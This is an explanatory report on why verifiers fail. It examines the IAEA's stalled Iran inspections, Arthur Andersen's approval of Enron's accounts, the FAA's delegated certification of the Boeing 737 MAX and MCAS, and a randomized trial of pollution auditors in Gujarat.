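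The IAEA's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with eight abstentions. Sanctions are unlikely because Russia and China can veto them, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). An accountant who withholds a clean report can expect investors and banks to react, but when the IAEA withholds a conclusion, the consequences depend on governments that may disagree about who is to blame.

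The dispute continued in November, when the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and argued that nothing technical prevented inspectors from returning (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Iran's ambassador replied that blaming Iran reversed cause and effect (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). The IAEA still did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was or whether it contained nuclear material (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026).

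If inspectors return, they can no longer rely on their old measurements and seals at the bombed sites. They will have to find and measure the uranium again, and some of it may be under rubble or scattered by the explosions. The new balance could therefore show a large amount of uranium unaccounted for even if Iran has hidden nothing, and inspectors would struggle to tell such a loss from a diversion.

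## Why did Arthur Andersen approve Enron's accounts?

Enron, a Houston energy company, was one of the largest companies in the United States. On 16 October 2001 it announced a $544 million charge for its dealings with a partnership that its finance chief, Andrew Fastow, had set up. Three weeks later it admitted that its accounts had been wrong since 1997, and on 2 December it filed for bankruptcy. Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five biggest accounting firms, had given those accounts a clean report every year.

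In *Andersen Statement, 2 February 2002* (Accountancy Age, 2002), Andersen admitted an error of judgement over one partnership but said that Enron had withheld necessary information about another.

Most of the evidence for testing this defence comes from two investigations. Powers, Troubh and Winokur (2002) examined the partnerships for Enron's board in *Report of Investigation*. All three were Enron directors, and Winokur was already on the board when it approved the deals. Andersen showed them only some of its working papers and did not let them interview the staff who knew the audit. An Andersen spokesman dismissed their conclusions as "extremely self-serving", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Internal Report Cites Extensive Abuse at Enron*. The second investigation was by Neal Batson, an examiner appointed by the bankruptcy court, who took sworn statements from Andersen's accountants.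 *Final Report of Neal Batson, Court-Appointed Examiner* (Batson, 2003) set out what a court could conclude from the evidence, which is weaker than a verdict.

### Profits without cash

Suppose Enron agreed to supply the supermarket chain with electricity for ten years and expected to make $10 million a year from the contract. Most companies would report that profit as they earned it. Under *mark-to-market accounting*, Enron reported the estimated value of the whole contract as soon as it signed. At a discount rate of 8%, that would be about $67 million, before the chain had paid for any electricity. If Enron assumed a profit of $12 million a year instead, it could report about $81 million.

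The method works well for contracts that people trade every day. The value of any other contract depends on forecasts, which are as hard to audit as those behind the supermarket chain's stake in the delivery company.

A deal in Brazil shows how little cash such profits could involve. In September 1999 Enron sold 13% of a company that was building a power station at Cuiabá to one of Fastow's partnerships for $11.3 million. The station had serious construction problems, and Enron had struggled to find a buyer. The sale let Enron account differently for a related gas contract, and Enron booked $65 million of mark-to-market profit by the end of the year. It bought the stake back in 2001 for $14.4 million.

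Mark-to-market profits brought in little cash, so Enron had to borrow to keep investing. Batson explains that showing more debt would have endangered the credit rating its trading business depended on. Enron also valued many of its investments at market prices, so it had to report a loss whenever those prices fell.

Enron dealt with both problems through *special-purpose entities*, which are companies or partnerships that a business creates for a particular deal. If Enron could treat such an entity as independent, it could leave the entity's debts out of its own accounts and report gains on deals with it. To qualify as independent, the entity had to be controlled by outsiders who provided at least 3% of its capital and kept that money at risk. The rest could be debt. The SEC's staff regarded 3% as a minimum and said that the right level depended on the circumstances.

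### Chewco and the missing $6.6 million

In 1997 Enron wanted to buy out the Californian pension fund with which it jointly controlled JEDI, an investment partnership. This joint control had kept JEDI's debts out of Enron's accounts. To keep them out, Enron needed a new partner to take over the fund's stake for $383 million, so it helped create one, called Chewco. Michael Kopper, an Enron employee who worked for Fastow, ran Chewco.

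Enron could not find outside investors for Chewco. Barclays lent it $240 million, which Enron guaranteed, and JEDI lent $132 million. The remaining $11.5 million, almost exactly 3%, was supposed to be outsiders' capital. Kopper and a friend put in $125,000 of this, and Barclays lent the rest. The documents called these loans "certificates" and the interest "yield", so that Barclays could treat the money as a loan while Enron treated it as capital. Powers and colleagues say this was not unusual at the time.

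But Barclays wanted security, so JEDI wired the bank $6.6 million in cash to hold. More than half of the supposed capital was therefore not at risk, and Chewco failed the 3% test. When Enron corrected its accounts in 2001, it added $711 million of debt to the 1997 figures and removed a total of $405 million from its profits for 1997 to 2000.

Andersen charged $80,000 for reviewing the deal in 1997. Its chief executive, Joseph Berardino, told Congress that the firm had known that $11.4 million came from a large financial institution, but not that Barclays held cash as security. Powers and colleagues could neither confirm nor disprove his claim. But Andersen also audited JEDI, which had sent the cash. Andersen's working papers show that it knew of a $16.6 million payment from JEDI to Chewco, which included the $6.6 million, and had traced the payment to JEDI's records.

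The Texas State Board of Public Accountancy's *Petitioner's Amended Complaint*, filed in a disciplinary case against seven Andersen accountants, goes further, alleging that a partner, Thomas Bauer, knew that an Enron employee would have a stake in Chewco. Bauer had also read a loan agreement that put Chewco's total capital at exactly 3%, which left no room for an employee's money. When Bauer asked for Chewco's documents, Enron refused and said it had no access to them, although agreements Bauer had reviewed gave it access. The board argued that Bauer should have insisted, and should have considered whether Andersen could give an opinion at all. If these allegations are right, Enron hid the security and Andersen accepted a refusal that should have made it suspicious.

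### The Raptors

Enron set up four entities called the Raptors in 2000 to protect its reported profits from falls in the value of its investments. A company normally does this by *hedging*, which means paying an outsider to bear any loss. Many of Enron's investments were so large and hard to sell that it could not hedge them this way, so it used the Raptors instead and funded them mainly with its own shares. If an investment lost $100 million, Enron reported the loss together with a $100 million gain from a Raptor, and its profit stayed the same. But the Raptor could pay only by giving back the shares Enron had put into it.

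The outside capital came from LJM2, a partnership that Fastow ran. LJM2 put $30 million into the first Raptor. Enron then paid the Raptor $41 million for an option on Enron's own shares, and the Raptor paid LJM2 $41 million. LJM2 had recovered its $30 million and made $11 million, but Enron still counted the $30 million as capital at risk. The Raptor began to cover Enron's losses only after this payment, when LJM2 had little reason left to care about the terms.

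Enron dated the first Raptor's hedges 3 August 2000, although documents suggest that many were not agreed until mid-September. One hedge covered shares in a company called Avici, which had reached their highest price on 3 August and had fallen by about 40% by the end of September. The early date let Enron offset almost $75 million of losses on Avici. Powers and colleagues also found an administrative reason for using a single date. Andersen required a new 3% calculation for every deal, and using one date meant Enron had to do only one calculation.

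They also calculated what Enron's profits would have been without the Raptors:

| Quarter | Reported profit before tax ($ million) | Without the Raptors ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2000 | 364 | 295 |
| October–December 2000 | 286 | −176 |
| January–March 2001 | 536 | 281 |
| April–June 2001 | 530 | 490 |
| July–September 2001, before the cost of closing the Raptors | −210 | −461 |
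| Total | 1,506 | 429 |

The Raptors could cover Enron's losses only while Enron's share price held up. In late 2000 and early 2001 both the shares and the investments lost value, and by the end of March the Raptors were $504 million short. Enron promised them more shares and reported a loss of only $36.6 million. It closed them in September, which led to the announcement of 16 October.

Andersen helped to design the Raptors and charged about $1.3 million for the work. Powers and colleagues concluded that Andersen's accountants were in a position to understand all the critical features. Batson found one important exception, an unwritten condition that an Enron accountant had apparently hidden from Andersen. Under this condition, the first Raptor would not start hedging until LJM2 had received its $41 million. Even so, an auditor who traced the cash could probably have seen that LJM2 had its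 money back.

The problems with the third Raptor were easier to detect. Enron transferred shares in The New Power Company to it, valued at $10.75 each, shortly before New Power went public. Five days earlier, Enron had told some of its employees to expect a price of $18 to $20. Andersen accepted $10.75 because it matched the price in a private sale several months before. New Power went public at $21 about a week after the transfer, and LJM2 collected $39.5 million on a $30 million investment. This Raptor was also supposed to cover Enron against a fall in New Power's shares, but it had almost nothing except those shares to pay with.

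### What Enron hid and what Andersen knew

Some of Enron's deceptions would have been very hard for an auditor to find. Batson reports evidence that Enron's officers secretly guaranteed capital that was supposed to be at risk in some of its entities. An auditor cannot find a spoken promise in the files, and someone who has made one will probably deny it. Andersen's accountants said they would not have approved the accounting if they had known. Batson accepted that Enron had deceived them, but thought a court could still find that Andersen had overlooked obvious risks and should have planned its audit to look for such promises.

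In other cases Andersen had the facts and approved the accounts anyway. Enron borrowed heavily through *prepays*, loans in the form of energy trades, and reported the proceeds as operating cash flow. Prepays supplied all of its $1.2 billion of operating cash flow in 1999 and $1.5 billion of the $4.8 billion in 2000. In both years Andersen suggested that Enron disclose their effect, as Aquila, another Andersen client, had done. Enron refused, and Andersen decided that the accounts were not materially misleading without the disclosure.

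Andersen also knew how Enron treated its own shares. JEDI owned 12 million of them, and Enron reported part of any rise in their price as profit, although accounting rules generally forbid a company to count gains on its own shares as profit. Enron and Andersen had apparently worked out the formula for Enron's part together. It produced $126 million of income in the first quarter of 2000. A year later the shares fell, and Enron left out its $90 million part of the loss. Enron's accountants said Andersen had advised this because Enron was no longer recording the gains.

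### Objections inside Andersen

In May 1999 Benjamin Neuhausen, a senior Andersen accountant, warned David Duncan, the partner in charge of the Enron audit, about the first of Fastow's partnerships with Enron. Neuhausen thought the idea was terrible for Enron's business and foresaw "Conflicts of interest galore". In February 2000 John Stewart, of the group that advised Andersen's auditors on difficult accounting questions, wrote to his colleague Carl Bass about an early version of the Raptors. Stewart believed the entity was "nonsubstantive", meaning it had no real independent existence.

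Bass also objected to several of Enron's deals, according to internal emails that congressional investigators released in 2002. But the partner in charge of a client could overrule the advisory group. Enron's chief accounting officer, Richard Causey, complained about Bass, and in March 2001 Andersen took Bass off Enron matters. The Texas board later named Bass in its complaint as well, for helping to audit JEDI's 1997 accounts.

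The audit files did not always record the experts' doubts. In December 2000 Enron wanted the stronger Raptors to guarantee the weaker ones for 45 days, to avoid reporting a loss at year-end. Duncan's team agreed and wrote in a memo that it had consulted two partners in Chicago. On 12 October 2001, four days before Enron's announcement, the team amended the memo to say that the partners had advised against the arrangement. If they did, the team had overruled its own experts and left this out of the file for ten months.

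In early February 2001 senior Andersen partners met to decide whether to keep Enron as a client. They had figures showing how much Enron's profits depended on mark-to-market accounting and Fastow's partnerships, and a slide that described some of the judgements involved as "extreme". According to an email about the meeting, they discussed the partnerships at length and decided to keep Enron. They also planned to suggest that a committee of Enron's directors check whether the deals were fair. Fees could reach $100 million a year, according to the same email, but this did not trouble those present as long as the type of work was appropriate.

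A week later Duncan met the audit committee, the directors who oversaw Enron's accounts. The slide now had "significant" in place of "extreme", though notes suggest that Duncan may have said "extreme" aloud. Andersen did not share its figures with the committee. Duncan told the directors that Andersen had reviewed the disclosures about the partnerships and would issue a clean report.

The directors had other reasons for doubt. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002) concluded, as The Independent reported, that "Much that was wrong with Enron was known to the board". But Andersen's approval gave them a reason not to ask further. When the board's finance committee first considered the Raptors, Causey told its members that Andersen was comfortable with the plan.

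### The shredding and the conviction

Sherron Watkins, an Enron vice-president, called an Andersen employee on 20 August 2001 to warn about Enron's accounting. The employee passed the warning on to senior managers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Enron Exec Warned Auditors on Practices*. In October Enron told Andersen that the SEC had opened an inquiry. Over the following weeks, Andersen's staff in Houston shredded large quantities of Enron papers and deleted computer files. They stopped in November, after the SEC sent Andersen a subpoena.

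A jury convicted Andersen of obstruction of justice in June 2002, and the firm gave up auditing listed companies that August. By then Congress had passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created a new regulator for auditors. In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the judge's instructions had allowed jurors to convict without finding that Andersen knew it was doing wrong. The ruling did not establish that the shredding was innocent, and the case did not settle whether the audits had been sound. Andersen had shredded some of the papers that might have helped to answer that question.

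### Deception, rules or dependence?

Deception best explains why Andersen approved the accounting for Chewco. Enron apparently concealed the cash that Barclays held, so Andersen could believe that the deal met the 3% test. Andersen's approval of the prepays and Fastow's partnerships needs another explanation, because Andersen knew about the prepays and its partners discussed the partnerships' risks before deciding to keep Enron as a client.

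Some critics blame accounting rules with exact cut-offs, which encouraged companies to satisfy the wording and ignore the purpose. The 3% rule let Enron treat an entity as independent even when the other 97% of its money came from loans that Enron might have guaranteed. Andersen's experts sometimes thought the same way. When a colleague suggested that one deal might conflict with the basic concepts behind the rules, Stewart replied that those concepts had "little to do with" everyday questions. Batson found that Andersen often accepted accounts that were only arguably within the rules and did not reflect what had really happened.

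Yet Chewco broke the 3% rule, and the Raptors probably did too. In September 2001 Andersen and Enron also found that they had overstated the company's net worth by $1 billion, because they had counted the Raptors' promises to pay for Enron shares as money already received. Stricter enforcement of the existing rules would have prevented much of the damage. Following the rules did not always protect an auditor legally, however, because a federal appeals court had held in 1969 that compliance was persuasive but not conclusive evidence that accounts were not misleading.

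The remaining explanation is that Andersen did not want to lose Enron, its largest client. For 2000, Enron reported fees of about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Batson gives a slightly lower total of $47.9 million, up from $26.5 million in 1998. Either total was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of about $9 billion, so the firm could have survived without Enron. The account mattered much more to the people who ran it, and in October 1999 a colleague congratulated them on raising its fees by 88%. At least 86 Andersen accountants had moved to Enron by 2000, some into senior finance posts, so the auditors were often checking the work of former colleagues.

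Andersen's conflict of interest was greater than the split between audit and other fees suggests, because Andersen also charged for advice on entities it would later audit. Enron paid it $5.7 million for advice on Chewco and Fastow's partnerships alone. An auditor who rejected one of those structures would have had to tell Enron that Andersen's own advice was wrong.

None of this proves that Duncan approved a deal to protect the fees, and an auditor can also give way to a client out of misplaced trust. The strongest evidence that Andersen depended on Enron is that it removed Bass after Enron complained, a month after deciding that Enron was worth keeping as a client. A later section covers experiments on whether payment changes auditors' judgement.

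## Why did the FAA certify the Boeing 737 MAX?

Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed less than five months apart, a Lion Air flight from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. All 346 people on board died. On both flights a faulty sensor set off software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down again and again until the pilots lost control. The FAA had certified the 737 MAX in March 2017.

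Andersen depended on Enron for fees. The FAA gets its funding from Congress rather than Boeing, but it depended on Boeing's engineers to do much of its checking.

### Boeing employees who act for the FAA

US law lets the FAA hand certification work to private people and companies, a practice called *delegation*. Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (2021) traces it to the 1920s, when private individuals helped federal agencies examine and test aircraft. For decades the government appointed engineers one by one. In 2005 the FAA created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which authorises a whole company to set up a unit of its own employees. These employees carry out tests and inspections and approve the results for the FAA. Boeing has had an ODA since 2009.

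The main argument for delegation is that the FAA is small. In 2021 its certification service had about 1,350 staff for about 1,600 manufacturers, and the Seattle office that mainly oversees Boeing had about 40. A manufacturer's engineers also know the design better than any outside inspector could. The FAA argues that delegating routine work frees its own staff for features that are new or dangerous. Congress also wanted quicker approvals, and in 2018 it told the FAA to make full use of its power to delegate.

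Delegated employees answer to the FAA when they do this work, and the FAA describes them as "legally distinct from" the companies that employ them. The FAA can reverse their decisions or withdraw their authority at any time. But Boeing pays their salaries and makes decisions about their careers. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the delegated employees who replied had perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. Boeing's ODA unit found no violations of the rules on undue pressure in seven internal audits in 2018 and 2019, although one audit found that staff lacked confidence in the process for reporting it.

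Boeing and the FAA divided the certification of the MAX into 93 plans. The FAA at first kept 58 and delegated 35, but the split changed over the five years of work. In September 2016, after Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful, the FAA delegated approval of the flight control computer, including MCAS.

### Why Boeing wanted MCAS to look familiar

Boeing built the MAX to compete with the Airbus A320neo. It fitted larger engines to the 737, a 1960s design, and placed them further forward, which made the nose more likely to pitch up in some conditions. MCAS corrected this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, without any command from the pilots. It relied on a sensor that measures the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air.

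The FAA certified the MAX as a changed version of the existing 737, so it examined only the changes and whatever they affected. Boeing also wanted 737 pilots to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines at least $1 million off each aircraft if the FAA required that training, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Southwest had ordered 200 aircraft and could buy 191 more, so the promise could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million.

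In June 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system called speed trim. According to the minutes, presenting it as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". An employee delegated to represent the FAA agreed with the plan. The committee had no evidence that this person told the FAA about it.

### From a mild correction to a dangerous one

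Boeing first designed MCAS for steep turns at high speed, which airline pilots rarely make. In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated without cause, and described the result as "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots will respond to such a problem within four seconds. One slow response is weak evidence about pilots in general, but it was a good reason to test more of them.

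Boeing nevertheless rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two classes below catastrophic, because it expected pilots to notice the movement and correct it. Boeing recorded the simulator result in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and at least four employees with authority delegated by the FAA knew of it. The committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA, and the rules did not require Boeing to do so.

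The 737 has two angle-of-attack (AOA) sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one. In December 2015 a delegated employee asked whether this made MCAS "vulnerable to single AOA sensor failures", but Boeing kept the design.

After test flights began in January 2016, Boeing needed to improve how the aircraft behaved close to a stall at low speed. On 30 March two senior managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the stabiliser further at low speeds. Christopher Hart, who later led an international review for the FAA, said MCAS went from "a relatively benign system" to "a much more aggressive system". One of the two managers, chief project engineer Michael Teal, later told the committee that he had not known at the time that MCAS relied on a single sensor or could activate repeatedly, and had not heard about the test pilot's ten-second response time.

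Within hours of that approval, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual. The FAA officials who agreed to this learned of the redesign only after the Lion Air crash. The committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the two decisions, but together they meant that the FAA's training experts were judging an aircraft they did not fully understand and that pilots did not know MCAS existed.

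Boeing did not reassess the hazards of MCAS after the redesign. On a test flight that June, MCAS worked against the pilot, and a delegated employee raised concerns about the effects of a faulty sensor. Boeing's test pilots dismissed the concerns. Another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague thought it was not, except that a pilot countering MCAS could "over time find themselves in a large mistrim", with the stabiliser far out of position.

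This happened on both flights. Whenever the pilots corrected the stabiliser, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later. It did so more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight. On the Ethiopian flight, the sensor connected to MCAS showed the nose about 75 degrees up, while the other showed a normal climb.

Boeing had a warning for such disagreements between the sensors, but it was inoperative on more than 80% of the MAX fleet. Boeing discovered this in August 2017, and a delegated employee accepted its plan to delay the fix until 2020. Boeing did not tell the airlines until after the first crash.

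### Which check would have caught it?

The best opportunity to catch the problem came in March 2016, when Boeing redesigned MCAS. If the rules had forced Boeing to repeat its hazard assessment, someone would have had to work out what MCAS would do shortly after take-off if its sensor failed. By Boeing's own analysis, the result could be catastrophic if the pilots took more than ten seconds to respond. The FAA does not let a single failure cause a catastrophe, so if pilots might take that long, Boeing would have had to use both sensors or limit what MCAS could do.

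A new assessment could still have repeated the old assumption about pilots. To test that assumption, Boeing or the FAA needed to put ordinary airline pilots in a simulator, give them a false sensor reading with all the alarms it would set off, and time their response. Telling the FAA about the 2012 result would have given its staff a reason to ask for that test.

The FAA had another chance to address the risk after the Lion Air crash. It estimated that, unless Boeing changed the software, there would be about 15 crashes over the life of the fleet and 2.68 deaths per million flight hours, about 27 times the rate it considered acceptable. It ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for countering MCAS. It judged that these would contain the risk until July 2019, the deadline for Boeing to change the software, but the Ethiopian aircraft crashed that March.

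### What the official inquiries found

The inquiries agreed that the FAA had not understood MCAS. They disagreed about how much was wrong with the system of certification.

Hart's team had 28 other members, from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) found that Boeing had described MCAS across many documents without assessing it in them as a complete function, and had not consistently updated the safety analysis as the design changed. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had too few specialists, and some of its engineers had little experience of key parts of the aircraft. The FAA also had very few experts in *human factors*, the study of how people interact with machines. The team thought that delegating a lot of work was not dangerous in itself if the FAA stayed closely involved, but the FAA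 knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's plans for itself.

The Transportation Department inspector general's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021) similarly found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process and still ended up with a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS, as quoted in AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues*. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary, an earlier report from the same office dates the FAA's first full explanation of MCAS to January 2019, almost two years after certification. The inspector general also concluded that Boeing's delegated employees were not independent enough.

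The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure was harsher, calling the FAA's oversight "grossly insufficient" and blaming regulatory capture. Several FAA employees had given examples of managers siding with Boeing against the agency's technical experts. In one case, managers overruled experts who objected to the lightning protection on another Boeing aircraft, the 787. In a draft survey of the FAA's safety staff, 49% of respondents believed the agency would not address safety concerns, and 43% thought it delegated too much to industry.

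The Special Committee to review the FAA's Aircraft Certification Process, appointed by the Transportation Secretary, had reached a more favourable verdict in January. Its *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020) called the system "effective" and recommended keeping delegation, with changes to make the delegated employees fully independent when they represent the FAA. The committee asked a wide range of people in the field whether certifying the MAX as a completely new aircraft would have made it safer. They consistently said no, but the committee still thought the FAA should look harder at how a changed part affects the rest of the aircraft.

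The Special Committee pointed out that deaths on air carriers had fallen from 80.9 per 100 million passengers in 1996 to 0.6 in the 2019 financial year. With about a billion passengers a year, that is about six deaths, so the figure clearly leaves out the 346 people who died in the two MAX crashes, both of which happened that financial year on foreign airlines. The decline is still good evidence that American aviation became much safer while companies did a great deal of delegated work. But, like the safety record of aircraft software, it does not show how much certification contributed.

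The committee also described its approach as collaborative and did not set out to find fault. This may have led people to speak more freely, but the House investigators were better placed to find out what Boeing had not disclosed, because they obtained internal emails and heard from whistleblowers.

### Compliant and unsafe

Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the MAX's certification had complied with FAA regulations. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee, and his staff argued that if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in five months, the regulations themselves must be at fault.

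The two crashes show that complying with the rules does not guarantee that an aircraft is safe. They do not show that the whole system is broken, because it had also approved many safe aircraft. Hart's team made the same point about compliance in general terms: as aircraft become more complicated, their systems interact in ways that nobody foresaw when writing the rules, so a manufacturer can satisfy every rule and still build a dangerous aircraft.

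The MAX's compliance is also less clear than either side implied. The Joint Authorities Technical Review asked the FAA to look again at three rules, including the one on stalls. Boeing also delivered about 200 aircraft with sensor warnings that it knew did not work, although the certified design required them. More importantly, MCAS was acceptable only if pilots responded as Boeing assumed. Under a more realistic assumption, it would have broken the rule against catastrophic single failures, so the FAA could not check compliance properly without checking that assumption.

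### Capture or lack of expertise?

The inquiries offer two explanations for the FAA's failure. One is *verifier capture*, in which a verifier comes to favour the auditee because of money, career ties, a shared outlook or dependence on the auditee for information. The other is that the FAA's engineers were honest and independent but did not know enough to ask the right questions.

If capture was the main problem, hiring specialists will achieve little, because managers who want to please Boeing can overrule them. The FAA would do better to protect staff who object, limit job moves between the agency and the industry, and stop Boeing from influencing the pay of people who act for the FAA. If the problem was a lack of expertise, those measures will help little, because an independent engineer who does not understand MCAS will approve it too. The FAA would then need more specialists, better training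 and earlier involvement in each design.

The dispute over lightning protection supports the first explanation. The FAA's own experts objected, and managers sided with Boeing. MCAS fits the second explanation better, at least inside the FAA, because nobody had fully explained the system to the agency's specialists, which made it hard for them to object.

But some Boeing employees with a delegated duty to represent the FAA knew about the test pilot's ten-second response, and one had asked about the single sensor. They had the technical knowledge but did not pass on what they knew, so a lack of expertise does not explain their silence. The House investigators did not establish the reason. Some may have feared for their careers, while others may have trusted their colleagues' reassurances or thought the FAA did not need to know. The committee accepted that not all of these failures to report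 broke the rules.

So the only people who understood MCAS worked for Boeing. More FAA experts would have helped only if someone had shown them the redesign and the simulator result. Making Boeing's delegated employees more independent would have helped only if they had also had a clear duty to report such information.

### What Congress changed

Congress acted on both explanations in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020.

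| Problem | What the 2020 act does |
|---|---|
| Pressure from the manufacturer | Makes it illegal to interfere with delegated employees; requires the FAA to approve each one |
| FAA staff too close to industry | Bars FAA employees from supervising oversight of a company they worked for in the past year; bans bonuses for meeting certification deadlines |
| Too little expertise | Authorises $27 million a year for three years to recruit and keep specialists, and $10 million a year for training |
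| Missing information | Requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical details of a design, including newly discovered ones, with fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| Untested assumptions about pilots | Forbids the FAA to delegate safety assessments until it has checked the assumptions about human behaviour behind them |

The last two would have applied most directly to MCAS. The act also repealed parts of the 2018 law that had directed the FAA to speed up certification.

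The FAA grounded the MAX for 20 months. Its review of the repaired aircraft (FAA, 2022) lists safety issues including MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, its repeated commands and how far it could move the stabiliser. Airlines had to install new software and a working sensor warning, and pilots had to train in a simulator after all.

In January 2021, Boeing reached a deal with prosecutors who had charged it with deceiving the FAA about MCAS. It agreed to pay a $243.6 million criminal penalty and more than $2 billion to airlines and a fund for the victims' families. It paid the FAA far less, $1.21 million, to settle two cases that included alleged pressure on delegated employees, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. A fine of that size is unlikely to deter a company that stood to lose hundreds of millions of dollars over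 simulator training.

The act also set up an expert panel, which spent a year examining Boeing. It read more than 4,000 pages of documents, looked at seven surveys and held over 250 interviews. Its 2024 report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, contains 27 findings and 53 recommendations. The panel thought Boeing's reorganised management of its delegated employees left fewer opportunities to interfere with them. But although the law had banned pressure on these employees, managers could still retaliate through salaries and through the rankings Boeing uses to decide whom to furlough first. Some of the delegated employees doubted that they could report problems safely.

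### The door plug and Boeing's restored powers

In January 2024, while the panel was finishing its work, a *door plug*, which covers an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX mid-flight. The design was sound, but workers at Boeing's factory had removed the bolts that held the plug in place and not put them back. A supervisor at the factory, Ed Pierson, had warned a senior manager in 2018 that pressure to meet the schedule was harming quality.

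Each finished aircraft needs its own certificate of airworthiness, separate from the approval of the design. The FAA took over issuing these certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019, and its own inspectors cleared the Alaska aircraft about ten weeks before the accident, so delegation does not explain why the aircraft passed its final check. Interior panels hid the place where the bolts should have been. An independent inspector who arrives at the end of production can miss a fault that someone watching the work would have seen.

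After the accident, the FAA limited Boeing to building 38 MAX aircraft per month, and it had raised the limit to 47 by the summer of 2026. It also began to return Boeing's power to issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX and the 787. Boeing had lost that power for the 787 in 2022 because of production faults. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued the certificates in alternate weeks. In July 2026 the FAA announced that it and Boeing were reaching similar findings and that Boeing could again certify all its 737 MAX and 787 aircraft (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). The change took effect on 20 July (Corry, 2026, *US FAA to allow Boeing self certify ALL of its B737 MAX*).

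Taking turns was a sensible test because it let the FAA compare Boeing's judgement with its own before relying on it. But Boeing's employees knew the FAA was comparing results, and they may become less strict now that it has stopped. The comparison also couldn't reveal faults that both sides overlooked, such as missing bolts behind a wall panel. The FAA says its inspectors will now have more time to look for defects earlier in production, where they would have had a better chance of noticing the missing bolts.

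The comparison covered finished aircraft, whereas the mistakes over MCAS concerned the design. Boeing (2026) announced that the FAA has since certified another version of the MAX, the 737-10, which has an improved angle-of-attack system. Boeing has also opened a new 737 production line, but *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026) reported in November that the company must complete an FAA audit before delivering aircraft from there.

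## Does it matter who chooses and pays the verifier?

The four routes to verifier capture (money, information, careers and outlook) often occur together, so a scandal such as Enron's rarely shows which one caused the harm. Separating their effects requires a comparison in which only one changes.

| Route | How it works | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | The auditee can replace a verifier who reports problems | The same verifier reports more problems when someone else chooses and pays |
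| Dependence on information | The verifier sees only what the auditee shows | The verifier's conclusions change after independent measurements or full access to documents |
| Career movement | Verifiers hope for a job with the auditee, or check the work of former colleagues | Verifiers who later joined an auditee had already treated it more leniently than their other clients |
| Shared outlook | Verifiers come to judge matters as the auditee does | Their private judgements favour the auditee even when they gain only by being accurate |

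Researchers have run experiments on payment and shared outlook, but there is less evidence on career movement. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) point out in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that companies often hire their own auditors, but their case that this causes bias relies mainly on psychology experiments in which people favour members of their own group.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

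The best evidence on payment comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting plants have had to hire a private auditor every year since 1996. The auditor visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off firms that filed false reports. Even so, some auditors were probably inventing their figures, since plants paid about $480 on average for an audit, while proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about $800.

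In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system. They took the 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat that had to have these audits and randomly assigned 233 to the new system for two years. The other 240 stayed under the old rules.

In the new scheme, the researchers chose each plant's auditor at random. Auditors received a fixed fee of about $900 from a central pool, whatever they reported. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter $700.

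Near the end of the second year, the engineers also visited plants under the old rules. They found that auditors there had reported false readings clustered just under the legal limit. For particles in boiler smoke, auditors reported 73% of plants at 75% to 100% of the limit and only 7% above it. The engineers found 19% in that range and 59% above the limit. If the plants had been aiming to stay just within the limit, the engineers would have found the same cluster. Across all pollutants, auditors reported nearly 85% of readings as legal, while the engineers found that 56% were.

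The new scheme cut this gap of 29 percentage points by about 80%. Some false reporting continued, with auditors putting 39% of the particle readings just under the limit, compared with 14% in the engineers' readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the legal limit under the new one. The result therefore cannot be due to better or more honest firms joining the scheme.

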